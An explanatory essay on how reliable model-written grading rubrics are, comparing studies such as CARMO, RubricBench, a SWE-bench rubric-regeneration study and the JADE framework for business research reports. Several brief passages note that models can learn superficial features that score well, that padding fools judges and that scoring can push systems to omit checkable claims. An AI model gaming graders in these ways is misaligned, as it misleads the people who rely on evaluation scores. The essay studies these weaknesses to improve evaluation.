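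Gupta and colleagues built CARMO, a system that asks a language model to write criteria for each query and then grade responses on them. They did so partly because a model trained against fixed criteria can learn to produce superficial features that score well, such as bullet points. They compared CARMO with a standard prompt that tells the judge to consider the same six general factors, such as accuracy and depth, for every query. Across three judge models and three sets of human preferences between responses, CARMO agreed with people more often than the standard prompt in seven of the nine comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. Its largest gain in agreement was from 88.5 to 93.3 per cent, with GPT-4o.

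On another test, RewardBench, CARMO's effect on accuracy depended on which model was the judge. On the difficult chat questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 62.8 per cent with a simple prompt that listed no criteria to 85.7 per cent with CARMO. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 73.9 to 69.2 per cent.

### Adapting to the query or to the report

These results mostly concern criteria tailored to the query. Such criteria are less adaptive than ones tailored to a single report, because a model that writes them without access to the reports has to predict what might go wrong. It might include a criterion about the lid, but it is less likely to include one about quoting a delivered price and then adding delivery again.

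Criteria drift is a better argument for reading reports first, because Shankar and colleagues' participants noticed faults they hadn't expected. But this doesn't show that each report needs its own criteria. The participants were building one set of checks for all 100 outputs, and they wanted to apply any new criterion to the whole set. Tkachenko and colleagues' system likewise bases a single rubric on sample answers, although such a rubric can still miss a fault that appears only in a later report.

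Gupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of adaptivity by testing two versions of CARMO with GPT-4o. One wrote criteria and graded in a single step, so the criteria could change from one response to the next. The other first wrote criteria for the query and then applied them to every response. The two-step version did better on almost every part of RewardBench. Gupta and colleagues attributed this to its more consistent criteria, although splitting the work into two steps may also have helped the judge.

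A paper that argues against fixed rubrics got its better results by fixing the criteria for each query before grading. The model may still write different criteria if someone runs it again on the same query, and Gupta and colleagues warn that this could make the results harder to reproduce.

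## How much do scores move when the criteria are written again?

Gupta and colleagues' warning about reproducing CARMO's results applies to any system in which a model writes the criteria. Rubric regeneration, which means writing a task's criteria again from scratch with the same procedure, can change the score of the same report.

Suppose an evaluator grades Report A, the one with the untested lid, ten times on the original three criteria, and the judge correctly gives it a score of 1 every time. The evaluator then has a model write the rubric again, and the certificate criterion now requires safety tests that cover every part that touches the drink. Report A fails that criterion, which has a weight of 3, so its correct score is now (0 + 2 + 1) / 6 = 0.5.

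### Two sources of error

The two errors that Gerek and colleagues distinguish, in the choice of criteria and in the judge's verdicts, both affect the score:

Score = true share + criteria error + verdict error

The true share is what the output would score if the rubric listed every requirement an expert would set and the judge made no mistakes.

When a judge grades the same output repeatedly on one rubric, the criteria error is the same each time. The scores therefore vary only because of verdict error, and averaging a hundred gradings would not reduce the criteria error. Education researchers have long separated errors in this way. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes a method that divides measurement error between sources such as the markers, the questions and the occasion. Marking one exam script five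 times shows how consistent the marker is, but not whether the student would have done as well on different questions.

Tests of rubric reliability often check only whether a judge gives the same verdicts when it applies the same criteria again. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) tested 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 applied each criterion five times to a proposed code change, and the verdict varied for 2 per cent of Sonnet's criteria and 9 per cent of Qwen's. The judge was largely consistent, but these results don't show whether another set of criteria would have produced the same score.

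### Three rubrics for each of 100 coding tasks

In a study published in November 2026, Gerek and colleagues measured both errors. Their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in Python software with tests that show whether a proposed code change, or patch, solves each one. For each of 100 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently wrote three rubrics, each time after exploring the software as it stood before the fix. The researchers then chose four patches per task: the developers' own fix and the AI systems' lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring attempts. GPT-5.4 graded each patch five times on each rubric.

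The particular criteria in the three sets of rubrics differed enough to change the scores. The sets were otherwise similar. They averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria per rubric, and they divided the weight between four broad topics, such as whether the patch does what the request asks, in almost the same proportions.

| Measure | Five gradings on one rubric | Three separately written rubrics |
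|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of a patch's score (scale 0 to 1) | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Rank agreement (Kendall's τ-b) | 0.960 | 0.732 to 0.750 |
| Tasks on which all four patches kept the same order | 63 of 100, across all five gradings | 33 to 37 of 100, between any two rubrics |

For the three-rubric column, the researchers averaged the five gradings on each rubric, which removed most of the verdict error. The standard deviation was still about four times as large as on a single rubric.

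Kendall's τ-b compares two rankings of the same items, one pair of items at a time:

τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and N is the total number of pairs. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. τ-b ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Four patches make six pairs, so with no ties and one reversed pair, τ-b is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Leaving ties aside, an average of 0.96 means about one reversed pair for every eight tasks, and an average of 0.74 means about six.

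The four patches were also fairly easy to rank, because the researchers had picked low, middle and high scorers. When they graded all 1,451 AI submissions for the 100 tasks once with each rubric, τ-b between rubrics was only 0.67 to 0.68. A submission's score changed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another.

In each of these rankings, all the patches for a task were graded on the same criteria, but another rubric by the same writer might have ranked them differently. An evaluator who uses only one rubric can't tell whether the order would change.

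Verdict errors can still be large in individual cases. For one task, four systems submitted patches that made the same effective change and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. The standard deviation of 0.020 on a fixed rubric also depends on the judge's settings. It rose to 0.030 when the judge reasoned at medium effort, and the average scores of 107 of the 400 patches moved by more than 0.10.

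### Averages hold up better than single scores

The rubrics' average ability to separate good patches from bad ones changed much less. Gerek and colleagues measured it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the software's tests scores higher than a randomly chosen one that fails for the same task. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The three sets of rubrics had average AUROCs of 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818 across the 77 tasks that had both passing and failing patches, and differences this small could be due to chance.

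AUROCs changed more on individual tasks than on average. The per-task AUROCs from two sets of rubrics had a correlation of only 0.58 to 0.74. New rubrics often separated good patches from bad ones better on some tasks and worse on others, and these changes largely cancelled out in the averages.

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) found similarly steady averages. It ran its whole procedure for deriving rubrics five times, using a different sample of human preferences each time. The five sets of rubrics differed, but average results on four benchmarks varied with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Without the rubrics, the standard deviation was about 0.1.

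Changing the judge has a similar effect. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judges grade 32 language models on 100 tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between their scores for individual outputs averaged only 0.72.

Averages can still move a lot when another part of the procedure changes. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how often model-written rubrics reward dishonest answers. On 45 difficult tasks, they kept the rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the set-up of the model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. The measured rate was 33.3 per cent with one set-up and 75.6 per cent with another.

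### How many tasks make a reliable comparison?

The figures from the coding study give a rough idea of how many tasks an evaluator needs. Suppose two systems each produce one output for the same task, and a judge scores each output once on its own separately written rubric. Each score has a criteria error with a standard deviation of 0.081 and a verdict error of 0.020. If all these errors are independent, their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the difference between the scores is:

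√(2 × (0.081² + 0.020²)) ≈ 0.12

Two equally good outputs would then differ by 0.2 or more about one time in ten, if the errors follow a normal distribution. If the judge grades both outputs on one fixed rubric, only the verdict errors vary from one grading to the next, and the figure is:

√(2 × 0.020²) ≈ 0.03

Averaging over n independent tasks divides the standard error by √n. For an average gap of 0.05 to be twice its standard error, that error must fall to 0.025. The evaluator therefore needs (0.118 / 0.025)², or about 22.3, so 23 tasks. With fixed rubrics, the evaluator needs (0.028 / 0.025)², or about 1.3, so 2 tasks.

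Two tasks are enough to show only that the result would repeat on the same two rubrics, not that the same system would win on another pair of equally sensible rubrics. The changed rankings in the coding study suggest that a different system might win. Neither calculation accounts for a system being better at some tasks than at others, so in practice more tasks would be needed.

Regrading an output on the same rubric does little to reduce the larger error. Averaging five of the judge's scores on one rubric lowers the error only from about 0.083 to 0.081, while averaging one score from each of three separately written rubrics lowers it to about 0.048. Using three rubrics costs more, because a rubric in the coding study cost about 25 cents to write and each grading about half a cent. But the evaluator can reuse the rubrics for every output on the same task.

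All these estimates assume that the errors are independent. If the two rubrics for a task tend to be harsh or generous together, part of the criteria error cancels out, and the evaluator needs fewer than 23 tasks. But if the criteria favour the same system on every task, adding tasks won't remove the error. Gerek and colleagues found signs of such a bias. Among patches that passed the tests, those that resembled the developers' fix scored 0.872 on average, and those written differently scored 0.777. Some criteria apparently described the developers' solution rather than what any solution had to do. A system that writes code in the developers' style could therefore gain an advantage across tasks, and three rubrics by the same writer might share the bias.

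*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about judges. If a judge favours one system, adding tasks doesn't reduce the error, but adding other judges does. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who suspects a rubric writer is biased should add other writers.

### What changes when another model writes the criteria?

Early research on regenerating criteria compared their wording, not the scores they produced. *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators* (2023) compared ten sets of criteria that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for the same task. The wording was similar each time, and the paper concluded that a model can write consistent criteria. But small differences in wording can change a verdict. Report A passes if the criterion requires a certificate "for this model", and fails if it requires one "for every part of this model".

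Scores can also move when the criteria stay the same and only their presentation changes. Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o grade student essays on several criteria. On organisation, its rank agreement with human markers was 0.497 when it graded each criterion separately and 0.448 when it graded them all at once.

In GER-Eval, an experiment in *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five language models wrote criteria for four kinds of text: an assistant's answers, casual dialogues, news summaries and biomedical summaries. The models agreed on the most general qualities. "Relevance" appeared 55 times across the 60 combinations of model, type of text and prompt. They differed more on criteria specific to the task. For dialogues, GPT-4o's specific criteria included humour and politeness, Qwen2.5's included empathy and knowledge, and Llama 3.3's only specific criterion was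 engagement.

Siro and colleagues conclude that models evaluate consistently when they use their own criteria, but that evaluation is "fragmented" across models. To test consistency, they had each model apply its own criteria with and without examples of graded outputs. They report that most correlations between the two sets of scores were above 0.8, but their table shows this for only 8 of the 20 combinations of model and type of text. The test also measures only how consistently a model applies its criteria, not whether it would write the same ones again.

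To test differences between models, they had other models apply criteria written by GPT-4o or Llama. Agreement between judges depended heavily on the text. For dialogues, the intraclass correlation, the measure of agreement that Lin used, was between 0.73 and 0.81 on Llama's criteria. On GPT-4o's criteria it ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. For biomedical summaries it was below 0.2 on every criterion from either model, and close to zero on some.

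The models' criteria may not have caused the low agreement on biomedical summaries. When the same judges used criteria written by people, their agreement on these summaries was still no higher than 0.31. The judges may have lacked the medical knowledge to apply anyone's criteria. The results for dialogues don't support a general conclusion that it is a mistake to generate rubrics once and use them with every model, although Chen and colleagues' survey cites GER-Eval as showing this.

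*GenRubric* (2026) gives clearer evidence that who writes the rubric affects the ranking. It covers 700 queries in healthcare, finance, law and research, including 100 from ResearchRubrics. Eight models answered each query, and the researchers ranked the answers once with an expert's rubric and once with a model's. When Qwen3.5 wrote the model's rubric, the τ-b between the two rankings was only 0.24, far below the 0.73 to 0.75 in the coding study, although the tasks and answers also differed. A model that repeatedly misses the same requirements could write very similar rubrics every time and still disagree with the expert.

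### What if the writer has read the report?

In the coding study, a model rewrote the criteria for each task without seeing any patch. It knew only roughly how many criteria to write, based on the length of the developers' fix. The study's results therefore apply most directly to query-specific criteria, and even for those, they come from one model writing about small changes to Python software.

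No published study appears to have measured how much a report's score changes when a model writes its report-specific criteria again. Lin and colleagues report a variation of 1.12 per cent across three runs of JADE, but that figure doesn't separate the effects of new criteria and new verdicts.

The effect could be larger or smaller than in the coding study. A long report contains hundreds of claims, and a model that picks a few to check may pick different ones each time. In the tumbler example, an added criterion about the lid lowered Report A's score from 1 to 0.67. If the added criterion had instead been whether the factories accept the minimum orders in the table, which they do, the score would have stayed at 1. But if a report contains a serious mistake, the model might write a criterion about it every time, which would make the score steadier than one based on criteria written without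 seeing the report.

Researchers could find out by repeating Gerek and colleagues' experiment, this time with reports. They would have a model read each report and write several sets of criteria for it, then have a judge grade the report several times on each set.

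## Are criteria written after reading the report any good?

Repeatable criteria can still be the wrong ones, so evaluators also need to know whether a judge reaches better verdicts when it reads the report before writing its criteria. The next section describes Lin and colleagues' test of a version of JADE that uses only report-specific criteria. In most other experiments, the model instead sees the task alone, a few sample answers, or two competing reports before it writes criteria.

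### What a report shows and what it hides

Reading first helps the judge see which claims the report makes and which ones its conclusion depends on. A judge that opens the test report for Report A's top-ranked factory and finds only a steel body listed has good reason to ask about the plastic lid. Report B's recommendation depends on the argument for paying a higher unit price, so the judge can focus its questions on that argument.

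But the report also influences which criteria the judge thinks of. Report A is a table of certificates, minimum orders and freight estimates, and a judge that has just read it will probably write criteria about those three things. If the report never mentions import duty, nothing in it prompts the judge to ask about duty, even though duty might cost the buyer more than freight.

The judge may also fit its criteria to a first impression. For example, if its first impression of Report B is favorable, it may check only whether the argument is clear, and the result will support that impression.

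A judge that reads two reports together can catch some omissions. If Report B includes import duty, the judge can notice that Report A leaves it out. Chen and colleagues' survey puts all criteria based on a model's outputs in one category, "behavior-grounded", but an experiment with two reports may be weak evidence about a judge that reads only one.

### How good are the criteria that models write?

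In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared criteria written by models with criteria written by people. Their benchmark, released in March, contains 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference. They chose pairs that could fool a superficial judge, for instance because the worse response was at least one and a half times as long. For each task, people wrote 2 to 10 yes/no questions without seeing the responses, so that the responses couldn't influence the questions. The models also wrote their criteria from the task alone.

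The table gives the percentage of pairs in which four of the judges chose the response that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report a gap of 27 per cent between human and model-written rubrics. This is a difference in judging accuracy, in percentage points. DeepSeek was 84.9 per cent accurate with human rubrics and 57.8 per cent with model-written ones. Across all seven judges tested, the gap was between 22 and 28 points. It doesn't mean that 27 per cent of the models' criteria were wrong. It also doesn't show whether reading a response helps, because nobody read one before writing the rubrics. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, which are easier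 to judge.

The models' criteria were often about the wrong things. Five methods for writing rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria, and between 54 and 76 per cent of the criteria they produced matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria "hallucinations", although a criterion that no annotator wrote can still be reasonable.

One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric required a response to say so and to define which cases it covered. The model's rubric called for particular software libraries and treated "all the cases" as a requirement, so it favoured a response that falsely claimed to cover everything over one that admitted its limits. If the model had read the honest response before writing its rubric, it might have realised that the request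 was impossible. If it had read only the other response, it might have gone on to check the code.

Writing more criteria didn't help. When GPT-4o mini drew on 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent. But Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate with two randomly chosen human-written criteria (75.4 per cent) than with its own full rubric (58.0 per cent).

*RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness on HealthBench and ResearchRubrics when models wrote criteria from the query alone. The models' criteria shared little wording with the experts', and another model rated the match in meaning as only moderate. Models wrote criteria closer to the experts' when they were shown expert criteria for similar queries.

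Models can also learn from old answers which criteria are useful. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, published in June, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model compare answers to tens of thousands of earlier tasks and collect criteria that distinguished the preferred answers from the rejected ones. For a new task, their system picks six of these criteria before it sees any response. On RubricBench, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this raised accuracy from 59.0 per cent with self-written rubrics to 82.8 per cent, close to the 83.1 per cent with human-written ones.

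On safety tasks, the system scored 83.8 per cent, still below the 92.5 per cent for human rubrics. RubricBench also takes some of its pairs from the dataset that Sun and colleagues used for training. They removed overlapping examples, but those that remained may have been similar enough to improve the system's results. Even so, the result suggests that a judge can find good criteria without reading the report it is grading, if it has learnt from enough other reports.

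### Does it help to see sample answers?

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (February 2026), Shen, Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of showing a judge sample answers before it writes a rubric. They used response pairs from JudgeBench, where one response is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake, and from PPE, which records which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Each judge wrote its own rubric, either from the task alone or after also reading eight sample answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The samples didn't include the responses being compared, and the judge applied the same criteria to both responses in a pair.

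| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after reading samples | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Written after reading samples, then refined | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the task alone made both judges less accurate than they were with no rubric. Ties may explain part of the drop. The method selects a response only if its score is higher, so vague criteria that both responses meet produce no preference.

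For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the full repair recovered the full 12.7-point loss and added another 17.7 points. Most of that recovery came from the samples, before any refinement. But in the other three columns, rubrics based on samples were slightly worse than no rubric until Shen and colleagues refined them.

JudgeBench questions have right answers, so some of the samples may have helped because they contained those answers, much as official answers helped the judges in Lin's experiment with exam questions. Samples helped more when they came from a different model than the responses being judged, which supports this explanation. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, refined criteria based on samples from Gemini alone gave 72.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.3 per cent for samples from GPT-4o alone, which had also written both responses in every JudgeBench pair. A judge that reads only the report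 it is grading has no outside samples to draw on.

The refinement aims to reduce an upper limit on the probability that the weighted criteria choose the wrong response:

P(error) ≤ exp(−½ × (Σwᵢμᵢ)² / V)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, μᵢ measures how much better than guessing that criterion separates good responses from bad ones, and V is the variance of the criteria's combined errors. The formula assumes that every criterion is at least slightly better than guessing. Adding a second, equally good criterion doubles the fraction if the two make independent errors, but doesn't change it if they always make the same errors. A judge that reads Report A and writes three questions about the same certificate may therefore gain little more than it would from one.

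To apply this idea, Shen and colleagues' system splits a criterion into narrower ones if more than two of the eight samples meet it. It also drops criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, removes near-duplicates, and adjusts the weights so that criteria that tend to agree don't count too heavily. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to about 20.

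In July, *Many Voices, One Reward* reported a similar benefit from reading just one sample. The model first answers the question, then writes criteria with its own answer in view and applies them to every response. With five models and three benchmarks, this was more accurate than writing criteria from the question alone in all 15 combinations, by 3 to 13 points and by 9.5 on average. The experiment didn't include a judge with no rubric, so we can't tell whether either kind of criteria was better than none.

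The same paper found that criteria written after reading a sample answer still have gaps when they reflect only one point of view. Its main method has a model write separate criteria as a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on JudgeBench was 40.9 per cent with one general rubric, 45.1 per cent with five general rubrics pooled, and 55.1 per cent with the five roles. All three versions used a sample answer. In one example, a user asked for an analysis of every company listed on NASDAQ. The general rubric required the complete list, while the criteria from the combined roles required the response to say that such a list was impractical.

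### Criteria for a pair of reports

*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tested context-aware criteria on research reports. The criteria assess a report's reasoning, without checking its facts, on eight dimensions such as internal consistency and whether the evidence supports the main claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the query and the two reports being compared. For each dimension, it writes a comparison question, points to the passages to inspect, and gives examples of good and bad reasoning. The judge then applies the same criteria to both reports, as a grader would after reading both tumbler reports.

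In a comparison on 200 sampled pairs of reports, judges received no rubric, general definitions of the eight dimensions, or the context-aware criteria. A judgement counted as correct only if the judge chose the same report as the human experts, whichever report it saw first. Every judge was most accurate with the context-aware criteria and least accurate with no rubric. On the whole test set, a judge that Zhao and colleagues trained for the task reached 73 to 75 per cent accuracy with the context-aware criteria.

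Three people also compared reports under the same three conditions. Any two of them agreed 70.1 per cent of the time with no rubric, 78.7 per cent with the general definitions and 81.7 per cent with the context-aware criteria. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, rose from 0.37 to 0.67 to 0.71. Most of the gain therefore came from the general definitions, which an evaluator could have written before reading any report. Adapting them to each pair of reports added 3 points, which could be due to chance.

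People also helped make the criteria usable. The researchers inspected rubrics from several models before choosing Claude. Annotators then checked that each question matched its dimension, that the examples fitted the question, and that they could inspect the suggested passages. They sent faulty rubrics back for Claude to rewrite. The results may not hold for a system that uses its model's criteria without these checks.

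The accuracy figures also favor a judge that has the context-aware criteria, because the experts used those criteria when they decided which report was better. This helps the judge match their decisions even if the criteria overlook something important. If Claude had forgotten to ask about a weak assumption, the experts and the judge might both have ignored it. An independent test would compare the judge's choices with those of experts who had never seen Claude's criteria.

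Zhao and colleagues also tested whether padding could mislead judges that used criteria written for each pair of reports. They lengthened 300 reports by repeating points in different words. Padding misled judges more consistently than the other superficial changes they tried, and several judges often preferred the longer version. In a separate test, they removed logical steps from reports' arguments. OpenAI's o3 was relatively poor at penalising the gaps, perhaps because it filled them in itself.

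### Criteria for a single answer

CriticGen is the closest system to a judge that writes criteria for one report, although it grades answers to reasoning and mathematics questions. Du and colleagues asked people to rate CriticGen's criteria and a fixed checklist of about the same length for 240 question-answer pairs, on a scale from 1 to 5. CriticGen's criteria averaged 3.97 for relevance, and the checklist averaged 3.33. For coverage, meaning whether the criteria included the main ways the answer could fail, the averages were 4.24 and 4.03.

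Reading the answer seems to have improved relevance more than coverage. That would make sense if reading an answer shows which of its claims to check but not what it leaves out. However, the checklist already scored well on coverage, so coverage had less room to improve.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of reading the answer from that of reading the question, because CriticGen saw both, whereas the checklist was the same for every question. Criteria written from the question alone might have received equally good ratings. People rated the criteria, not the verdicts a judge reached with them, so the ratings don't show whether a judge using CriticGen's criteria would rank answers more accurately.

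### When the judge asks the right question

Even a well-chosen criterion helps only if the judge applies it correctly. On RubricBench, even the best judge got about 15 per cent of pairs wrong when given criteria written by humans. In one case, a user needed complete code to replace an existing function. The judge noted that one response failed this requirement, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

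*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether judges notice mistakes in the work of research agents, which are AI systems that search for information and write reports. The researchers had a model add one specific mistake to a report or to a record of an agent's steps. Two people checked that the mistake was in the edited version and not in the original. The judge scored each version separately on fixed dimensions, such as relevance and faithfulness to the evidence, and succeeded only if it scored the original higher.

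The best judges scored the original above the damaged version in 45.7 per cent of cases for mistakes in reasoning, 54.5 per cent for mistakes in using tools, and 47.5 per cent for mistakes in reports. In the remaining cases, roughly half, they scored the damaged version at least as high. Equal scores counted as failures, so these figures don't mean that the judges did about as well as tossing a coin.

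Judges did better when they looked at a small part of the work at a time. For reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 32.5 to 56.9 per cent, and GPT-5.4's from 38.0 to 55.3 per cent. Without the scoring dimensions, their success rates on small parts were only 23.2 and 34.8 per cent. The improvement from looking at small parts may be the best argument for reading a report before writing criteria, because a judge can then write a precise question about a particular passage. But it also made some mistakes harder to see, such as drifting away from the user's question.

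Newer models may find more of the mistakes, but a judge has to write the right criterion and then apply it correctly. If a judge writes a criterion about the lid in half of its gradings, and correctly finds in half of those that nobody tested it, Report A will lose marks for the untested lid in only a quarter of gradings.

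## How does JADE try to combine the two, and does it succeed?

A judge that reads only Report A may write a good question about its certificates but leave out import duty. JADE is designed to rely less on that one reading. Before any report is read, a model uses expert guidance to write a checklist for the query. A model then reads the report and writes more questions about its particular claims, and a fact-checking agent looks those claims up on the web. In a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Lin and colleagues compare this to a two-person review team in which one person follows expert guidelines and the other checks facts.

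Lin and colleagues work at Accio, part of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and they developed JADE on questions about business purchasing.

### The checklist for the query

JADE starts from 17 "skills", short guides written by experts. Four cover the user's main aim, such as finding a supplier, seven cover the kind of information needed, such as a price comparison, and six cover constraints, such as certification or shipping. Each skill belongs to a label, and the labels on a query determine which skills apply. Experts can label a query in advance, or a trained classifier can predict its labels.

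The tumbler request would plausibly get labels for supplier sourcing, certification and shipping. The skill for supplier sourcing requires direct links, contact details, and terms such as minimum order and lead time. It also includes the landed cost, which is the unit price plus freight, import duties and insurance. A checklist based on this skill should therefore include import duty, even if neither report mentions it.

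A model then turns the selected skills into yes/no questions:

Query checklist = LLM(query, selected skills)

The instructions call for 4 to 6 questions on a simple query and 8 to 15 on a complex one, with each question checking one thing. By default, a requirement has a weight of 5 or 10 and a critical flaw has a weight of −15. Only an active mistake, such as recommending products the user didn't ask for, counts as a flaw. An omission doesn't, because the report already loses the marks for that requirement. The checklist should always cover whether the report says so when it can't fully meet the request, and whether it mentions the risks of what it recommends.

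### The checklist for the report

The model next writes report-conditioned criteria:

Report checklist = LLM(query, report)

This checklist has 4 to 10 items, and the instructions tell the model to focus on claims that could affect the user's decision. Evidence items are facts to verify, such as a price, a certificate or the contents of a cited page. Reasoning items check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, or whether the report states its main assumptions. A reasoning item can list the evidence items it depends on. Each item must make sense to someone who hasn't seen the report, so it can name a product and a price range but can't just say "verify the price claim".

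An agent with Google Search then checks each fact, starting with the source the report cites, if there is one. The agent is instructed not to fail a claim over wording. For example, 18/8 and 304 are two names for the same stainless steel, so a page that mentions only one can support a claim about the other. The agent answers yes or no and gives its confidence and evidence. JADE turns the result into a verification score between 0 and 1.

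The agent must also answer "no" if it can't verify a claim. Suppose Report B's importer quoted a delivery price by email. The price may be correct, but a web search won't find it, and the agent would treat it like an invented one.

### How one false fact changes the score

A judge gives each question a verdict of 0, 0.5 or 1. JADE then applies what Lin and colleagues call evidence-dependency gating. If a question depends on a fact whose verification score is below a threshold, τ, the question earns nothing, however sound the reasoning looks:

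gᵢ = 0 if any fact behind question i scores below τ; otherwise gᵢ = sᵢ

Reasoning = Σ(wᵢ × gᵢ) / Σ|wᵢ|

Score = Reasoning × Evidence

As before, sᵢ is the verdict and wᵢ is the weight, and |wᵢ| is that weight without any minus sign. The evidence score combines the verification scores of all the facts. Lin and colleagues say it accounts for supporting evidence, opposing evidence and confidence, but they don't give its exact formula or a value for the threshold τ. The example below assumes a plain average for the evidence score and a threshold of 0.5.

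Suppose Report A recommends its top-ranked factory because the tumbler has passed safety tests. The fact-checker opens the test report, sees that it covers only the steel body, and scores the claim 0.2. Two other claims in Report A score 1 and 0.9.

| Question | Checklist | Weight | Verdict | After gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does each supplier have a certificate for this model? | Query | 10 | 1 | 1 |
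| Does the report estimate the full landed cost? | Query | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do the safety tests justify the top ranking? | Report | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Before gating, the reasoning score is (10 + 2.5 + 10) / 25 = 0.9. After gating, it is (10 + 2.5 + 0) / 25 = 0.5. The evidence score is (0.2 + 1 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.7, so the final score is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

The false claim lowers both parts of the score. Without gating, the final score would have been 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The heavy penalty is appropriate for the claim about the lid, since a buyer who trusted the recommendation could end up with tumblers that can't be sold. But it also encourages systems to leave out claims that might fail.

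But JADE catches the problem only if the model writes the right evidence item. If the item had been "verify that the factory has a genuine test report for this model", the claim would have scored 1. The question about the ranking would have kept its marks, and the final score would have been 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.87. A small change in the item's wording can therefore raise the same report's score from 0.35 to 0.87.

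The threshold can have a similar effect. Report A's final score would be 0.40 if the claim about safety tests scored 0.49, but 0.72 if it scored 0.51. A slight increase in the fact-checker's confidence from one run to the next could therefore nearly double the final score.

### When the conclusion survives the mistake

Lin and colleagues illustrate their method with a user who wants to sell made-to-measure cashmere coats for 999 to 1,199 Canadian dollars. One report converts this to about 730 to 875 US dollars. The fact-checker looks up the exchange rate, finds that the conversion is about 1.5 per cent too high, and gives the claim a score of 0.015. JADE then gives no credit to the pricing argument that depends on that claim.

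In the quoted passage, the report argues that the coats would cost far more than the $300 to $400 average for wool coats. At the correct rate, the range is about $719 to $863, which is still roughly twice the average. The report also qualified its figure with "approximately". The fact-checker was right that the figure was slightly off, but the error doesn't change the conclusion.

Gating works better in another example from the same request. A report recommends a coat in Coral Pink because the colour company Pantone supposedly named it Color of the Year for 2026, and the seller could benefit from the publicity. Pantone actually chose a white called Cloud Dancer. The argument depends on the false fact, so it deserves no credit. A judge without web access might have praised the idea.

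There is a more general argument for gating. Chen and colleagues discuss GEAR, a study of how rubrics combine verdicts. GEAR found that adding up weighted verdicts treats criteria as independent. If one criterion is a prerequisite for another, a response can get credit it hasn't earned. Gating prevents this, but JADE's version doesn't distinguish a fact the whole argument depends on from one that could be slightly wrong without harm.

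*HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has an even stricter gate. It scores a report's citations, claims and final answer in that order, and a report that fails at one stage gets zero for every later stage. This makes sense if the answer depends on a single chain of evidence, but a supplier search usually has several independent parts. A wrong freight estimate for one factory is little evidence that the report is wrong about another's certificate.

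*CompareDR* (2026) keeps its rubric fixed but has a more flexible rule for changing scores. After the initial grading, a model reviews each score alongside new evidence about the facts behind it. To change a score, the model must identify the premise that the evidence has changed and explain why the report now belongs at a different level of the rubric. Under this rule, the pricing argument for the coats could keep its marks. However, the model must make another judgement, about whether a mistake matters, and that judgement may differ from one run to the next. JADE's rule is cruder, but it always gives the same result for the same verification scores and links between items.

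### What JADE found on BizBench

To test JADE, Lin and colleagues built BizBench, a set of 150 real business queries. They started with about 10,000 queries, filtered them automatically, and had experts pick those that were realistic and needed analysis. The final set has 68 queries about finding suppliers, 42 about finding products, 28 about market research and 12 about developing a product. One user asked for at least 80 popular, unusually designed kitchen products on Amazon. Another wanted help with a $350 Christmas mystery box for Australian pet owners.

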